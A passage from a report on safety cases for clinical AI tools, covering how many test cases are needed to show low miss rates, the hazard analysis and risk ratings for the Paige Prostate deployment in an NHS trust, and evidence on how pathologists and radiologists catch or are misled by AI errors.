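The test therefore needs 149 patients with cancer, because only they can show whether the tool misses cancers. If 5% of patients have cancer, the manufacturer would need about 149 / 0.05 = 2,980 consecutive patients to get 149 cancers on average, but would get fewer nearly half the time. To be 95% sure of getting enough, the manufacturer should plan for about 3,400 patients.

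Even a good tool can fail a test that allows no misses. A manufacturer can allow one or two misses if it sets the number beforehand and includes more cancers in the test.

| Misses allowed | Cancers needed | Patients at 5% prevalence | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,980 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 4,720 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 6,260 | 39% |

The last column shows that a tool with half the permitted miss rate would probably fail all three tests. A manufacturer that wants a good chance of proving the claim therefore needs a much larger test or a much better tool. The plan should also fix the size of the test in advance. The manufacturer might otherwise be tempted to stop after 149 cancers if there are no misses and continue if there is one, which would invalidate the 95% figure.

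The cancers also have to be independent. Slides from one patient's tumour look alike, so a tool that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. This means 149 slides from 30 patients provide much less evidence than 149 slides from 149 patients.

The test data also have to represent the cancers that occur in clinical use. Collecting known cancers from an archive is much cheaper than testing thousands of consecutive patients, but an archive contains only cancers that somebody found. Faint cancers that clinicians tend to miss will be scarce in it, even though a tool could be most useful or most dangerous for these cancers. Testing consecutive patients avoids this bias only if the investigators follow up those with negative results long enough to discover the cancers that everyone missed.

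In one of the retinal study's best results, the system sent none of the 252 patients who needed urgent referral to observation only. This is strong evidence that the error is uncommon, but by the same arithmetic it shows only that the rate is below about 1.2%. In a service with 1,000 urgent patients a year, up to 12 such errors would be compatible with the result.

### Why each subgroup needs its own count

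Suppose 10% of the patients with cancer belong to one ethnic group. The 149 cancers in the test will include about 15 from that group. If the tool misses none of them, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate in the group is below about 18%, since 0.82^15 is roughly 0.05.

The test might not reveal a problem in the group. A tool that missed 10% of the group's cancers and no others would have an overall miss rate of 1%, which meets the overall requirement. It would also have about a one in five chance of finding all 15 of the group's cancers in the test (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21).

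To make the 2% claim for the group, the manufacturer needs 149 cancers from that group. If patients arrive in their natural proportions and the prevalence is the same, it would have to test about 29,800 people. Recruiting extra patients from the group makes the task manageable, as long as the analysts do not then report the enlarged sample's overall miss rate as that of the whole service.

No manufacturer can do this for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and scanner. It is more sensible to start with groups where there is a reason to expect a difference, such as younger patients in whom a cancer looks unusual, or a group that was scarce in the training data. For the remaining groups, the safety case should give the number of cases and the confidence limit next to the result. The upper confidence limit on the miss rate is nine times as high after no misses in 15 cancers as after none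 in 149.

Regulatory authorisation does not guarantee that anyone has done this work. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public FDA documents for 903 devices. Only a little over half of the devices had a reported clinical performance study, and about a quarter had documents stating explicitly that there had been no such study. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave sex-specific data, and about a quarter addressed age groups.

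These figures describe what manufacturers reported publicly, so some manufacturers may have tested subgroups without saying so in the summary. Some devices, such as software that only improves image quality, may also need less clinical evidence than a tool that detects cancer. But a hospital cannot rely on evidence it has not seen, so before buying a diagnostic tool, it should ask the manufacturer for the number of cases and misses in each group that matters locally, and treat a missing answer as a gap in Goal 2.3.

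### What explanations can add

A test shows how often a model is right but not why. Explainability methods describe what influences a model's output, so they can sometimes expose a weakness before the model is used at another hospital. One example of such a weakness is the Epic sepsis model's dependence on antibiotic orders.

Jia and colleagues match several of these methods to roles in a safety case. Their case study is a model that helps decide when intensive care patients can come off a ventilator.

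| Method | What it provides | Use in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature relevance | A ranking of the inputs by their influence on the output | Clinicians can check whether the model relies on medically sensible factors. |
| Counterfactual examples | The smallest change to a patient's data that would change the output | Testers can see how easily a slight change reverses a recommendation. |
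| Influential instances | The training cases that most affected the model | Experts can check the labels that matter most. |

The last method is useful because nobody can carefully recheck thousands of training labels. If the model misclassifies a test patient, developers can trace which training cases contributed most to the error. They may find a wrong label or a type of patient with only a handful of examples, and can then correct the data.

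A feature ranking is weaker evidence because a clinician has to judge whether it looks reasonable. A model could rely on all the right factors and still give one of them too much weight. Jia and colleagues still prefer rankings to extracted rules for this purpose, partly because clinicians agree more easily on which factors matter than on the exact rules for a complex decision. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a separate argument pattern for claims about interpretability.

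Jia and colleagues conclude that explainability methods are valuable but not enough on their own to assure safety. Tests are still needed to show how well the model performs, because even a perfectly understandable model may miss too many patients. They also see no role for these methods in showing that the software is built correctly and gives the same output for the same input, which has to be shown through ordinary software engineering.

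The explanation may also misrepresent the model, because many methods produce a simplified account of a network after its training. With images, a method may highlight a region without showing what the model recognised there. If it highlights a tumour, for example, the model might be responding to a pen mark at the tumour's edge. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer a model that is simple enough to understand directly if it performs about as well as an opaque one. They also point out that developers must produce new explanations whenever they update the model.

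The retinal system is a partial version of that approach. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from the scan to the referral, and it had the same error rate of 5.5%, so using a readable map between the two networks did not measurably reduce accuracy. When the system failed on the unfamiliar scanner, the first network marked layers of retina that did not exist, and its five copies produced strikingly different maps of the same scan. Software could withhold a result when the maps disagree in this way. But if all five maps are right and the second network still chooses the wrong referral, the maps do not explain why. A clinician would have to notice the mistake, and showing that clinicians do so requires separate evidence.

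## Deployment assurance in a hospital

Goal 3 of the pattern, that the deploying organisation keeps the risks acceptable, depends on local details that a manufacturer may not learn from testing a model, even on thousands of slides. These include how a particular hospital will send slides to the model and how the results will get back to the right patients. The 2025 safety case by Jia and colleagues is a worked example of an argument for this goal, and they found little published work of the same kind. They wrote it during Articulate Pro, a project that introduced the Paige Prostate Suite at three NHS trusts, and they describe the deployment at one of them. The case covers the suite's detection and grading modules but not a third module, which detects cancer growing along nerves, because that finding has less effect on immediate treatment.

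The team mapped how the hospital would use the software, searched the map for hazards, rated the risks and listed the controls. It then compared its findings with the manufacturer's hazard log and turned them into an argument in GSN. Anything missing from the map will also be missing from the later steps. For example, if the map leaves out the program that removes patients' names from slides, nobody will ask what happens when that program fails.

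### Mapping the work and the data

The team drew two maps. The clinical map follows the tissue from biopsy to diagnosis. A clinician takes needle samples from several parts of the prostate, and the laboratory sets each sample in a block of wax. Technicians cut three thin sections from each block, put two on one slide and the third on another, then stain and scan the slides. The detection module assesses each image, and if it finds suspicious tissue, the grading module grades it. The pathologist reads the slides and can click an "AI button" to reveal the modules' output, but the diagnosis is the pathologist's own decision.

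The software assesses one slide at a time, whereas the pathologist reports on each sample and then on the whole case, which is all of a patient's samples. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) report the project's clinical results in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. They counted at least 14,000 slides in 1,613 cases, or about nine per case. An error on one slide may therefore make no difference to a patient whose other slides clearly show cancer.

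The technical map shows how data moves between the systems. The laboratory's record system uses specimen and stain codes to select the slides that the software can read. The hospital did not want Paige's system to have direct access to patients' identities, so the images are sent without them, and the laboratory's system must then match each result back to its patient.

Despotou and colleagues warn that an unrealistic model of a service leads to irrelevant conclusions, and they advise having people who know the work review the model. Jia and colleagues simplified their published technical map because the connections differ between hospitals. Their map is a good illustration, but a hospital preparing its own case would need a full one, since failures may start in tools that a simplified map leaves out.

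### Finding hazards with guidewords

The team searched both maps with SHARD, the guideword method that the York sepsis researchers used to find sudden changes in dose. SHARD adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to computer systems. The company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1960s, according to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a page on a UK Ministry of Defence site. In a HAZOP, people with experience of the system use guidewords to identify ways it could depart from its intended behaviour, then record the causes, consequences and safeguards for each. For example, applying "omission" to the software's flag leads them to consider a slide with cancer that the software does not flag.

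The list of hazards refers to three software outputs. A marker shows the spot where the software detects the strongest evidence of cancer. A tissue map fades out everything the software does not classify as suspicious. The Gleason score adds the number of the most common tissue pattern to the number of the highest other pattern, so a cancer that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. In practice, scores run from 6 to 10.

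| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | H1. The software does not flag a slide that contains cancer. |
| Commission | H2. The software flags a slide that contains no cancer. |
| Incorrect | H3. The flag is right, but the marker points to benign tissue. |
| Incorrect | H4. The flag is right, but the tissue map shows only part of the cancer. |
| Incorrect | H5. The flag is right, but the tissue map shows benign tissue as well as the cancer. |
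| Incorrect | H6. The flag is right, but the tissue map shows only benign tissue. |
| Incorrect | H7. The flag is right, but the Gleason score differs from the reporting pathologist's. |
| Late | H8. The output arrives late. |

A marker on a less aggressive part of a cancer does not count as H3, because the marker is meant to show where the software is most certain of cancer, not where the cancer is worst. H7 is worded as "differs" because experts often disagree about grades and more than one score may be reasonable. A wrong tumour length is not a separate hazard, because the software calculates the length from the tissue map. For example, if two samples lie very close together on a slide, the software may treat them as one, draw too large a map and overstate the tumour's length.

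The team set aside the guideword "early" because they judged that early output has no practical meaning here. That seems too quick, since in concurrent reading a pathologist can open the output before forming an opinion, and considering "early" would naturally lead a team to ask what happens then. Jia and colleagues do discuss over-reliance on the software, but as a subject for future research. A different team might have used the guideword differently. Despotou and colleagues note that the results of failure modes and effects analysis, a related method, vary between teams, and the same is probably true of SHARD.

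The list also fits poorly with earlier work that shares two of its authors. *Development and Piloting of a Software Tool* (Habli, Jia and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a hazard in health IT should be a clinical condition with an obvious link to harm. A late diagnosis is therefore a hazard, but a power failure is only a possible cause of many hazards. H1 to H8 lie between the two, because they describe what the software displays. Under the 2019 criteria, the hazard would be that a pathologist reports a cancer as benign, and H1 would be one of its causes. Jia and colleagues focused on the software because they wanted to establish how it behaves before studying how people respond to it. This focus lets a hospital count the software's errors, but several steps separate each error from any harm, which makes the risks harder to rate.

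### When a result reaches the wrong patient

With help from the pathology department's IT manager, the team also applied SHARD to the technical map and identified three possible failures: the software may fail to take in, analyse or display a slide; it may return a result late; or slide images may not match patients. The team treated all three as causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves, because a failed transmission harms a patient only if it affects their care.

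A mismatch could occur in many hospitals, but it is more of a concern here because patients' identities are removed. Suppose two men have biopsies on the same day and only the first has cancer. If the hospital's software swaps their results, the pathologist sees no flag for the first man and a flag for the second. The swap has produced both H1 and H2, although both of the model's results were correct.

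The hospital uses contextual launch to guard against a pathologist opening the wrong patient's results. The pathologist opens each patient's results through a unique link in the laboratory's record system. Without this link, the pathologist might have to look up the case in a second system that does not show the patient's name.

The link protects only part of the path. If someone in the laboratory puts one patient's tissue on a slide with another patient's code, the link will open the wrong result every time. A fault in the program that creates the links could cause the same error. Evidence for this control should therefore cover the whole path. The hospital could send slides of known identity through it and check each result. These tests could include awkward cases, such as two patients with the same name, a slide scanned twice, or a case that a pathologist has reopened. The variety of tests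 matters more than the number because a software fault tends to affect every case of a certain kind rather than a random few.

Jia and colleagues mention that the hospital may lift the requirement to remove identities if it adopts the software fully. This would remove the cause, in line with the preference in ISO 14971 for a safer design. But it would also give a supplier access to identifiable data, and a safety case about harm to patients does not cover the loss of privacy.

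### Errors in three patients' cases

Jia and colleagues describe three patients whose slides produced some of the hazards during the deployment. All three had cancer.

| Patient | Software's output | Pathologist's finding | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It flagged a slide and gave it a Gleason score of 6. | The slide was benign, with some inflammation. Another sample contained cancer. | H2 |
| B | It correctly flagged a slide, but the marker was on benign tissue. | The slide had a 0.6 mm area of cancer. The tissue map included it, along with some benign areas. | H3 and H5 |
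| C | It correctly flagged a slide and gave it a Gleason score of 8 (4 + 4). | The score was 7 (3 + 4). | H7 |

The errors for patients A and B did not change the overall diagnosis, because both had cancer in other samples. The disagreement over patient C could have mattered more, because patients with a score of 3 + 4 may have the option of active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and so delay or avoid treatment. A higher grade can rule this out, as it would have for one patient in the study by Browning and colleagues.

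Jia and colleagues present these cases as evidence that their method is effective. The cases show that the hazards occur in practice, but examples of hazards already on a list cannot reveal any that are missing from it. None of the cases is an example of H1, the missed cancer. Such examples are hard to collect because, if the pathologist also overlooks the cancer, nobody knows there was an error to report.

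### Rating the risks

The team rated all eight hazards with the matrix under which a missed cancer is a moderate risk. The version below adds definitions of the levels and each hazard's position.

| Probability | Negligible: no injury or a slight one | Minor: minor injury, recovery expected | Moderate: severe injury, recovery expected | Significant: death or permanent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
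| High: likely, often | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Major risk | Major risk |
| Medium: can happen, but not frequently | Minor risk | Moderate risk (H5) | Moderate risk (H7) | Major risk |
| Low: unlikely, rare, remote | Minor risk (H3, H8) | Minor risk (H4, H6) | Minor risk | Moderate risk (H1, H2) |

The team rated the severity of each hazard by its effect on treatment. They rated H1 and H2 as significant because whether a patient has cancer determines whether they enter the cancer pathway. A missed cancer can delay treatment, and a false diagnosis can lead to needless further biopsies. Errors in the tissue map are minor because the extent of the tumour matters less. Late output is negligible because the pathologist can report the case without the software.

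The rating of H7 is harder to defend. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong Gleason score could lead to too much or too little treatment and to possible long-term side effects, which sounds like permanent harm. They rated the severity "moderate" for two reasons. The first is that the grading module sees only slides that the detection module has flagged, but this does not make a wrong grade on a flagged slide any less harmful. The second, better reason is that doctors also consider blood tests, the stage of the cancer and other clinical data before they choose a treatment. The severity rating matters because, with a medium probability and significant severity, H7 would be a major risk, which the team's rules do not accept.

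The descriptions of the risk levels have a more basic fault. They mention only severity, while the matrix combines severity with probability. The team describes a minor risk as one in which no injury is possible, a moderate risk as one in which non-serious injury is possible, and a major risk as one in which death or serious injury is possible. Yet H1 is a moderate risk although its severity level includes death, and H4 and H6 are minor risks although their severity level is an injury. A low probability can reduce the risk level without changing how severe the possible injury is.

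The matrix could still be a reasonable guide to action, but a hospital manager who reads only the summary might conclude from the current descriptions that a missed cancer cannot be fatal. The team could remove the contradiction by describing each level as an instruction, such as "acceptable only if the benefits outweigh the risk".

The effect of the controls is also hard to judge. Habli and colleagues' 2019 method records an initial rating before controls and a residual rating after them. The Paige case gives each hazard a single rating, which applies after the software controls but before the pathologist acts. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether removing contextual launch, for example, would move H1 into the major category.

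### A missed cancer on a slide

The team found two possible causes of H1. The model may miss the cancer, perhaps because the slide is out of focus, or the result may belong to another patient. In either case the pathologist sees a message that the software detected no suspicious tissue, and the grading module does not run.

When the software misses cancer on a slide, the patient still gets the right overall diagnosis if other slides show the cancer. But if the only cancer is a small area on that slide and the pathologist also overlooks it, the patient may leave without treatment. The team rated severity by this second outcome but probability by how often the software misses a slide. This is cautious, because most missed slides should not lead to a missed diagnosis.

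The safety case lists five controls. Contextual launch deals with mismatched results, and Paige's testing and validation deal with errors by the model. The other three work through the pathologist:

- training with examples of the software's likely errors
- the instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision
- immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that helps pathologists decide whether doubtful tissue is cancer

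The last of these controls may weaken as the hospital uses the software. Browning and colleagues compared cases from before the project used the software with cases in which pathologists could consult it throughout. The share of cases in which pathologists ordered the extra stain fell from 39% to 24% at one trust, 26% to 14% at another and 40% to 21% at the third. They regard this as a saving, and it probably is in most cases, since a second opinion from the software can settle a doubt that once needed a test. But the safety case relies on the same test to catch the software's misses. If pathologists order it less often because the software found nothing, the control is no longer independent of the error it should catch.

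The five controls count as mitigation for this moderate risk, and the team concluded that H1 needed nothing further. The case would have been stronger if the team had also explained why the remaining risk is worth taking, for example by estimating how many cancers the software helps pathologists find.

### A correct flag that points to benign tissue

In H3, the software correctly flags a slide but puts the marker in the wrong place. The team analysed this hazard with a bow-tie diagram, which has the hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the event less likely, and controls on the right limit the harm. If all the controls are on the right, the team should look for a way to prevent the event.

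| Part of the diagram | Entry for H3 |
|---|---|
| Cause | The detection module misidentifies the suspicious area. |
| Controls before the event | Testing, tuning and validation of the model |
| Event | The software flags a slide with cancer, but the marker points to benign tissue. |
| Controls after the event | The tissue map, training not to rely on the marker alone, the instruction that the pathologist decides, and the pathologist's own reading |
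| Possible consequences | The pathologist finds the cancer anyway, or looks only at the marker and calls the slide benign. |

The worse consequence occurred in an earlier study of the software without the tissue map, when a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after seeing a misplaced marker. Jia and colleagues still rated the severity as negligible, because pathologists in the deployment found the cancer despite the error. They accept that they observed for only a limited period, and that the rating would have to change if pathologists began to search the rest of the slide less carefully.

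The team rated H3 more leniently than H1, because it rated H1 as though the pathologist would also miss the cancer and H3 as though the pathologist would find it. If it had rated both the first way, H3 would have significant severity and be a moderate risk. That would still be acceptable under the rules, but the team could not dismiss the hazard as needing no further action.

The tissue map is the main reason for the lower rating, and it worked for patient B because it included the cancer that the marker missed. But the detection module produces both the marker and the map. If the module does not detect the cancer on a slide, it may put the marker on benign tissue and also leave the cancer out of the map, so that H3 and H6 occur together. The map would then fade out the tissue that the pathologist needs to see. One patient is not enough to show that the map is an effective control. The hospital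 would need to find slides with misplaced markers and count how often the map still included the cancer.

### Comparing hazard logs

The team then compared its findings with the log Paige had compiled during development. The hazards changed only modestly, but the reasons for the changes are informative.

| Hazard | Change from the development log | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | Same risk | Contextual launch is an extra control, but removing identities adds a risk. |
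| H3 | Lower risk | The tissue map discourages pathologists from looking only at the marker. |
| H4, H5, H6 | More specific definitions | The UK and European version has a tissue map, which the version authorised in the US lacks. |
| H7 | More specific definition | The hospital uses the detection and grading modules together. |
| H8 | Same risk | No relevant change |

Jia and colleagues conclude that they found hazards nobody could have identified during development. The comparison does not fully support this. Paige designed the tissue map and both modules, so it could have foreseen H4 to H7, and its log already contained a general hazard of wrong grading or measurement. The mismatch that can follow the removal of identities is a better example, because it resulted from the hospital's own requirement, but the team treats it as a new way for H1 and H2 to occur rather than a new hazard.

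The team could make the comparison because it had access to Paige's log. A hospital without such a close relationship with the manufacturer may have less information. In England, it should ask for the manufacturer's DCB0129 documents before starting its own analysis, because NHS guidance describes the ISO 14971 risk management file as mainly for manufacturers and regulators.

### Building the argument

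The argument's top goal, G0, is that "sufficient controls are in place" for the risks of deploying the suite in the hospital. Its context is the particular hospital and the risk matrix. The team divided G0 by hazard, then each hazard by its causes and controls. The last column of the table shows where each part would fit in the wider pattern.

| Goal | Subject of the claim | Support | Place in the wider pattern |
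|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | Controls for all the deployment risks | G1 to G4 | Goal 3 |
| G1 | Missed cancers (H1) | G5 and G6 | Goal 3.1 |
| G2 | False alarms (H2) | G6 and G7 | Goal 3.1 |
| G3 | Partly wrong outputs (H3 to H7) | G8 | Goal 3.1 |
| G4 | Late output (H8) | G9 | Goal 3.1 |
| G5 | Misses by the model | Testing, validation, instructions, training and extra stains | Goals 2.3 and 3.2 |
| G6 | Results that do not match patients | Contextual launch | Goal 3.1 |
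| G7 | False alarms by the model | Similar controls to G5, plus the marker, which lets the pathologist check the suspicious spot | Goals 2.3 and 3.2 |
| G8 | Errors in the marker, tissue map or grade | Testing, validation, instructions and training, plus the tissue map for H3 | Goals 2.3 and 3.2 |
| G9 | Slides that the software fails to process | Repeated requests, warnings, error messages and safe software design | Goals 2 and 3.1 |

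G6 supports both G1 and G2 because one mismatch can cause a missed cancer for one patient and a false alarm for another. A fault in contextual launch would therefore weaken both goals. A diagram makes this obvious, while readers could easily overlook it in a list of hazards.

In the wider pattern, G0 would sit just below Goal 3. It is slightly weaker because controls can be in place without keeping the risk acceptable. G0 to G9 also omit Goal 3.3, the claim that the hospital can detect a decline in safety and withdraw the software. Jia and colleagues discuss monitoring as future work, but it is not yet part of the argument. G0 also doesn't specify a software version. Browning and colleagues list the project's versions as 1.2.0 for the detection module and 2.2.0 for the grading module.

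The five lowest goals, G5 to G9, have no evidence attached. Jia and colleagues say that it should come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's clinical safety team. Until that evidence is supplied, the argument sets out what the hospital would have to demonstrate but doesn't show that the controls work. Testing a model, for example, controls the risk of missed cancers only if the results are good enough.

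Browning and colleagues have since provided some of the missing evidence. All 11 pathologists in the project had training, and each viewed about 20 cases, both good and difficult. This supports the claim in G5 that the hospital trained its users, but it doesn't show whether the training helps them catch the software's mistakes.

### Checking the ratings against later results

Jia and colleagues lacked the data to count how often each hazard occurred, and they warn that other hospitals might rate the same hazards differently. They also could not judge how well pathologists and the software work together, and they regard their analysis as a first step towards doing so. The later results from the three trusts allow a partial check of the ratings.

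The figures for H1 and H2 in the table combine two phases of the project. In one, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before they saw the output, and in the other they could consult it at any time. The figures for H7 come only from the first of these and use grade groups, a simpler scale from 1 to 5 based on the Gleason score.

| Hazard | Team's rating of probability | Result across the trusts |
|---|---|---|
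| H1 | Low | No flag on any slide in 2 of about 740 cases with a definite cancer |
| H2 | Low | At least one flag in 35 of 192 benign cases (18%) |
| H7 | Medium | A different grade group from the pathologist's in 114 of 281 cases with cancer (41%), and a difference of more than one group in 26 (9%) |
| H8 | Low | 14 of 1,660 cases excluded because of problems with the AI platform (0.8%) |

The result for H1 is reassuring, but it is calculated per case. The software could miss cancer on several slides in a case and still flag another, so its miss rate per slide may be higher. The software was also scored against the final diagnosis of a pathologist who had usually seen its output, so a cancer that both missed would count as a benign case that the software got right.

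The software did much worse on tissue that is suspicious but not conclusively cancer, which pathologists report as atypical small acinar proliferation. It flagged nothing in 15 of about 55 such cases. Paige did not train the detection module to recognise it, and pathologists often disagree about it. But a patient with this finding may need closer monitoring, so missing it can still matter. None of the eight hazards covers such a miss, because H1 concerns only cancer.

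The rating for H2 depends on whether the team counts cases or slides. If a case has nine slides and errors are independent, a false alarm in 18% of benign cases corresponds to about 2% of slides. An older study, *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva and colleagues, 2021), shows the same effect, with the software's specificity at 93% for single biopsy regions but only 78% for whole patients. The team's scale has no numbers, so 2% of slides could reasonably be rated "rare" or "can happen, but not frequently", and the second rating would make H2 a major risk. Jia and colleagues say that false alarms are more likely than misses because Paige designed the software to favour sensitivity, but the three-level scale gives both the same rating.

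H7 is more difficult. Disagreement in four out of ten cases seems closer to "often" than to "not frequently", and a high probability would make this risk major too. The comparison is imperfect, because H7 concerns single slides and the study compared the highest grade in each case. The study also counted differences between grade groups 4 and 5, which usually have little effect on immediate treatment. Most disagreements probably do no harm, and in some the software may be right.

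The team defined H7 as any disagreement but rated its severity by the more serious ones. The ratings would be more useful if the hazard were split into differences that would not affect treatment and differences that might, such as those that remove the option of active surveillance. The hospital could then count each kind and set a limit for the second before looking at the results.

The figure for H8 is probably too low, because Browning and colleagues did not systematically record technical problems such as downtime. For the same reason, their study cannot show how often, if ever, a result reached the wrong patient. Contextual launch was the main control that the hospital itself added, and G6 still needs evidence that this control works.

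## The clinician as a risk control

In the Paige safety case, the instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision is a control for seven of the eight hazards, but Jia and colleagues had no data on how often pathologists catch the software's errors. A safety case that relies on a person needs such data, just as one that relies on an alarm needs evidence of how often the alarm sounds when it should.

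| What the hospital must show | How the control can fail | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A pathologist with a long queue of cases accepts the output to keep up. | Reading times at the normal workload |
| Information | The clinician sees the model's conclusion but not the facts that would contradict it. | A record of what is on the screen at the moment of decision |
| Competence | The clinician cannot recognise the error. | Results on test cases that include the tool's known errors |
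| Authority to disagree | Staff have to justify every departure from the output to a manager. | A written policy, and records of staff overruling the tool |
| A measured rate of catching errors | The team assumes that clinicians catch errors because the instructions tell them to. | The share of the tool's errors that clinicians correct with its output in front of them |

The first four conditions make it possible for a clinician to catch errors, but only the fifth shows that clinicians do catch them. Information matters most when the clinician has some that the model lacks. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient with sepsis is overloaded with fluid, even if the electronic record does not show it. A pathologist who looks at the same image as the software has less of an advantage, although the patient's other slides and blood tests help.

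### When both miss the same cancers

Suppose an AI tool misses 5% of cancers and clinicians working without it miss 10%. Among 1,000 people with cancer, the tool misses 50. If their errors are independent, clinicians will miss 10% of those 50, so both miss five people, or 0.5%. But if clinicians miss 40% of the cancers that the tool missed, both miss 20 people, or 2%.

| | Clinician finds the cancer | Clinician misses it | Total |
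|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the cancer | 870 | 80 | 950 |
| Tool misses it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The table shows the second case. The tool's miss rate is still 5% and the clinicians' is still 10%, so nobody could tell from those figures that the errors overlap. Multiplying them in a safety case would understate the number of patients missed by a factor of four.

The tool and pathologists miss some of the same cancers partly because small, faint ones are hard for both to detect. The tool's output can also change how the clinician searches the slide. If pathologists search less carefully after the tool reports nothing suspicious, they might miss 60% of the 50 cancers the tool missed instead of 40%, which would leave cancer undetected in 30 people. A team can measure the first effect by asking pathologists to read the missed slides without the tool. To measure the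 second, it has to show them the tool's wrong output.

Even the 2% figure assumes that clinicians act on every correct flag. In the table, 80 people have cancers that only the tool finds. If clinicians dismiss a quarter of those flags, another 20 people go undetected and the total rises to 4%. This is still well below the 10% that clinicians miss alone, so the tool could be well worth having even though the clinician is a weaker control than the multiplication suggests.

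### The Paige reader study

The study behind the FDA's authorisation of Paige's detection module recorded pathologists' readings of slides before and after they saw the software's output. The published version, *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023), covers 610 slides, more than the 527 in the agency's summary. Sixteen pathologists classified each slide as cancerous or suspicious, as benign, or as one they would defer for more information. They then saw the output and immediately classified the slide again, without being able to change their first answer. This produced 9,760 pairs of readings.

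Average sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, and specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%. The pathologists changed their answer in 797 pairs.

| First answer | Second answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right or deferred | 341 |
| Deferred | Right | 288 |
| Right | Deferred | 114 |
| Right or deferred | Wrong | 54 |

Raciti and colleagues counted a deferral as a correct answer, because extra stains or a second opinion would most likely have led to the right diagnosis. Only 74 of the 341 improvements were changes from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, so the other 267 must have been deferrals. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the extra tests would have shown, but the pathologists did not carry them out.

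Raciti and colleagues attribute 46 of the 54 changes for the worse to the software. (A caption in the article gives the share as 0.08%, but 0.08% of all pairs is eight, the number of changes not attributed to the software, so the caption probably has the two groups reversed.) In 12 pairs, a pathologist correctly called a slide benign, then changed the answer to cancer after a false alarm.

In the most worrying changes, four pathologists each withdrew a correct diagnosis of cancer on one slide, although the software had correctly flagged all four slides. Raciti and colleagues think these were probably transcription errors. On one of the slides, however, the software's marker was on benign tissue, and Jia and colleagues cite this case as a sign that a misplaced marker can mislead. The pathologist may have looked at the marked spot, seen benign tissue and concluded that the first impression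 was wrong, or may have entered the wrong answer. We cannot tell which from a single reading. We also cannot estimate how often misplaced markers mislead, because the article does not report how many other markers were misplaced.

The study provides little evidence of how well pathologists catch cancers that the software misses, because it missed only five of the 190 cancerous or suspicious slides. Four of those showed atypical tissue, and the fifth contained 0.2 mm of cancer. The software alone had a sensitivity of 97.4%, slightly above the 96.6% that pathologists achieved with its help. Pathologists must therefore have rejected its correct flags more often than they caught slides it had missed, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. They were better at rejecting false alarms, which raised specificity above the software's own 94.8%.

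Paige funded the study and employed most of the investigators. The pathologists also worked from single slides without clinical information, and the sample had an unusually high share of tiny cancers, so the figures do not apply directly to a hospital.

### Relying on the output too much or too little

Automation bias is easiest to study when researchers decide which advice is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part of the experiment wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

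Experience helped, but even the experts chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with bad advice. This is strong evidence that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but a poor estimate of how often it does so in practice. Few hospitals would buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, and choosing the wrong category does not always change a patient's care.

Clinicians can also benefit too little from a tool. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest, which operators fail to recognise in about a quarter of cases. In a randomised trial in Denmark, the software recognised cardiac arrests better than the operators did, yet operators who received its alerts did not do significantly better than those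 who did not. The trial did not investigate why. Sujan and colleagues suggest that too many false alarms may have reduced the operators' confidence in the software, or that these operators were already so good that there was little room to improve. Either way, a safety case that assumed operators would act on the alerts would have overstated the benefit to the service.

At the end of the project in the three NHS trusts, Browning and colleagues surveyed the 11 pathologists who had used Paige's software. All eight who answered felt confident, for most of their cases, that tissue the software had not flagged would turn out to be benign. They ranked support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function. Yet in the phase in which pathologists recorded a diagnosis first, only 77% to 83% of the cases without a flag were benign in the final report. Most of the others contained atypical tissue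 rather than definite cancer, so the pathologists' confidence may be reasonable for cancer but less so for atypical tissue.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on a tool for long enough may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths and the rest in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

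A fall of this size within three months is alarming if AI caused it, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

The Paige safety case treats late output from the software as a minor risk because pathologists can report cases without it. They can do so safely only while they keep their skill, which a hospital could check by having each pathologist report some cases unaided every year.

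### Trials of the whole arrangement

A hospital does not always need a separate figure for how much the clinician reduces risk. If a trial shows that patients do at least as well when clinicians work with the AI as when they work without it, the result already reflects the errors that clinicians caught, missed or introduced.

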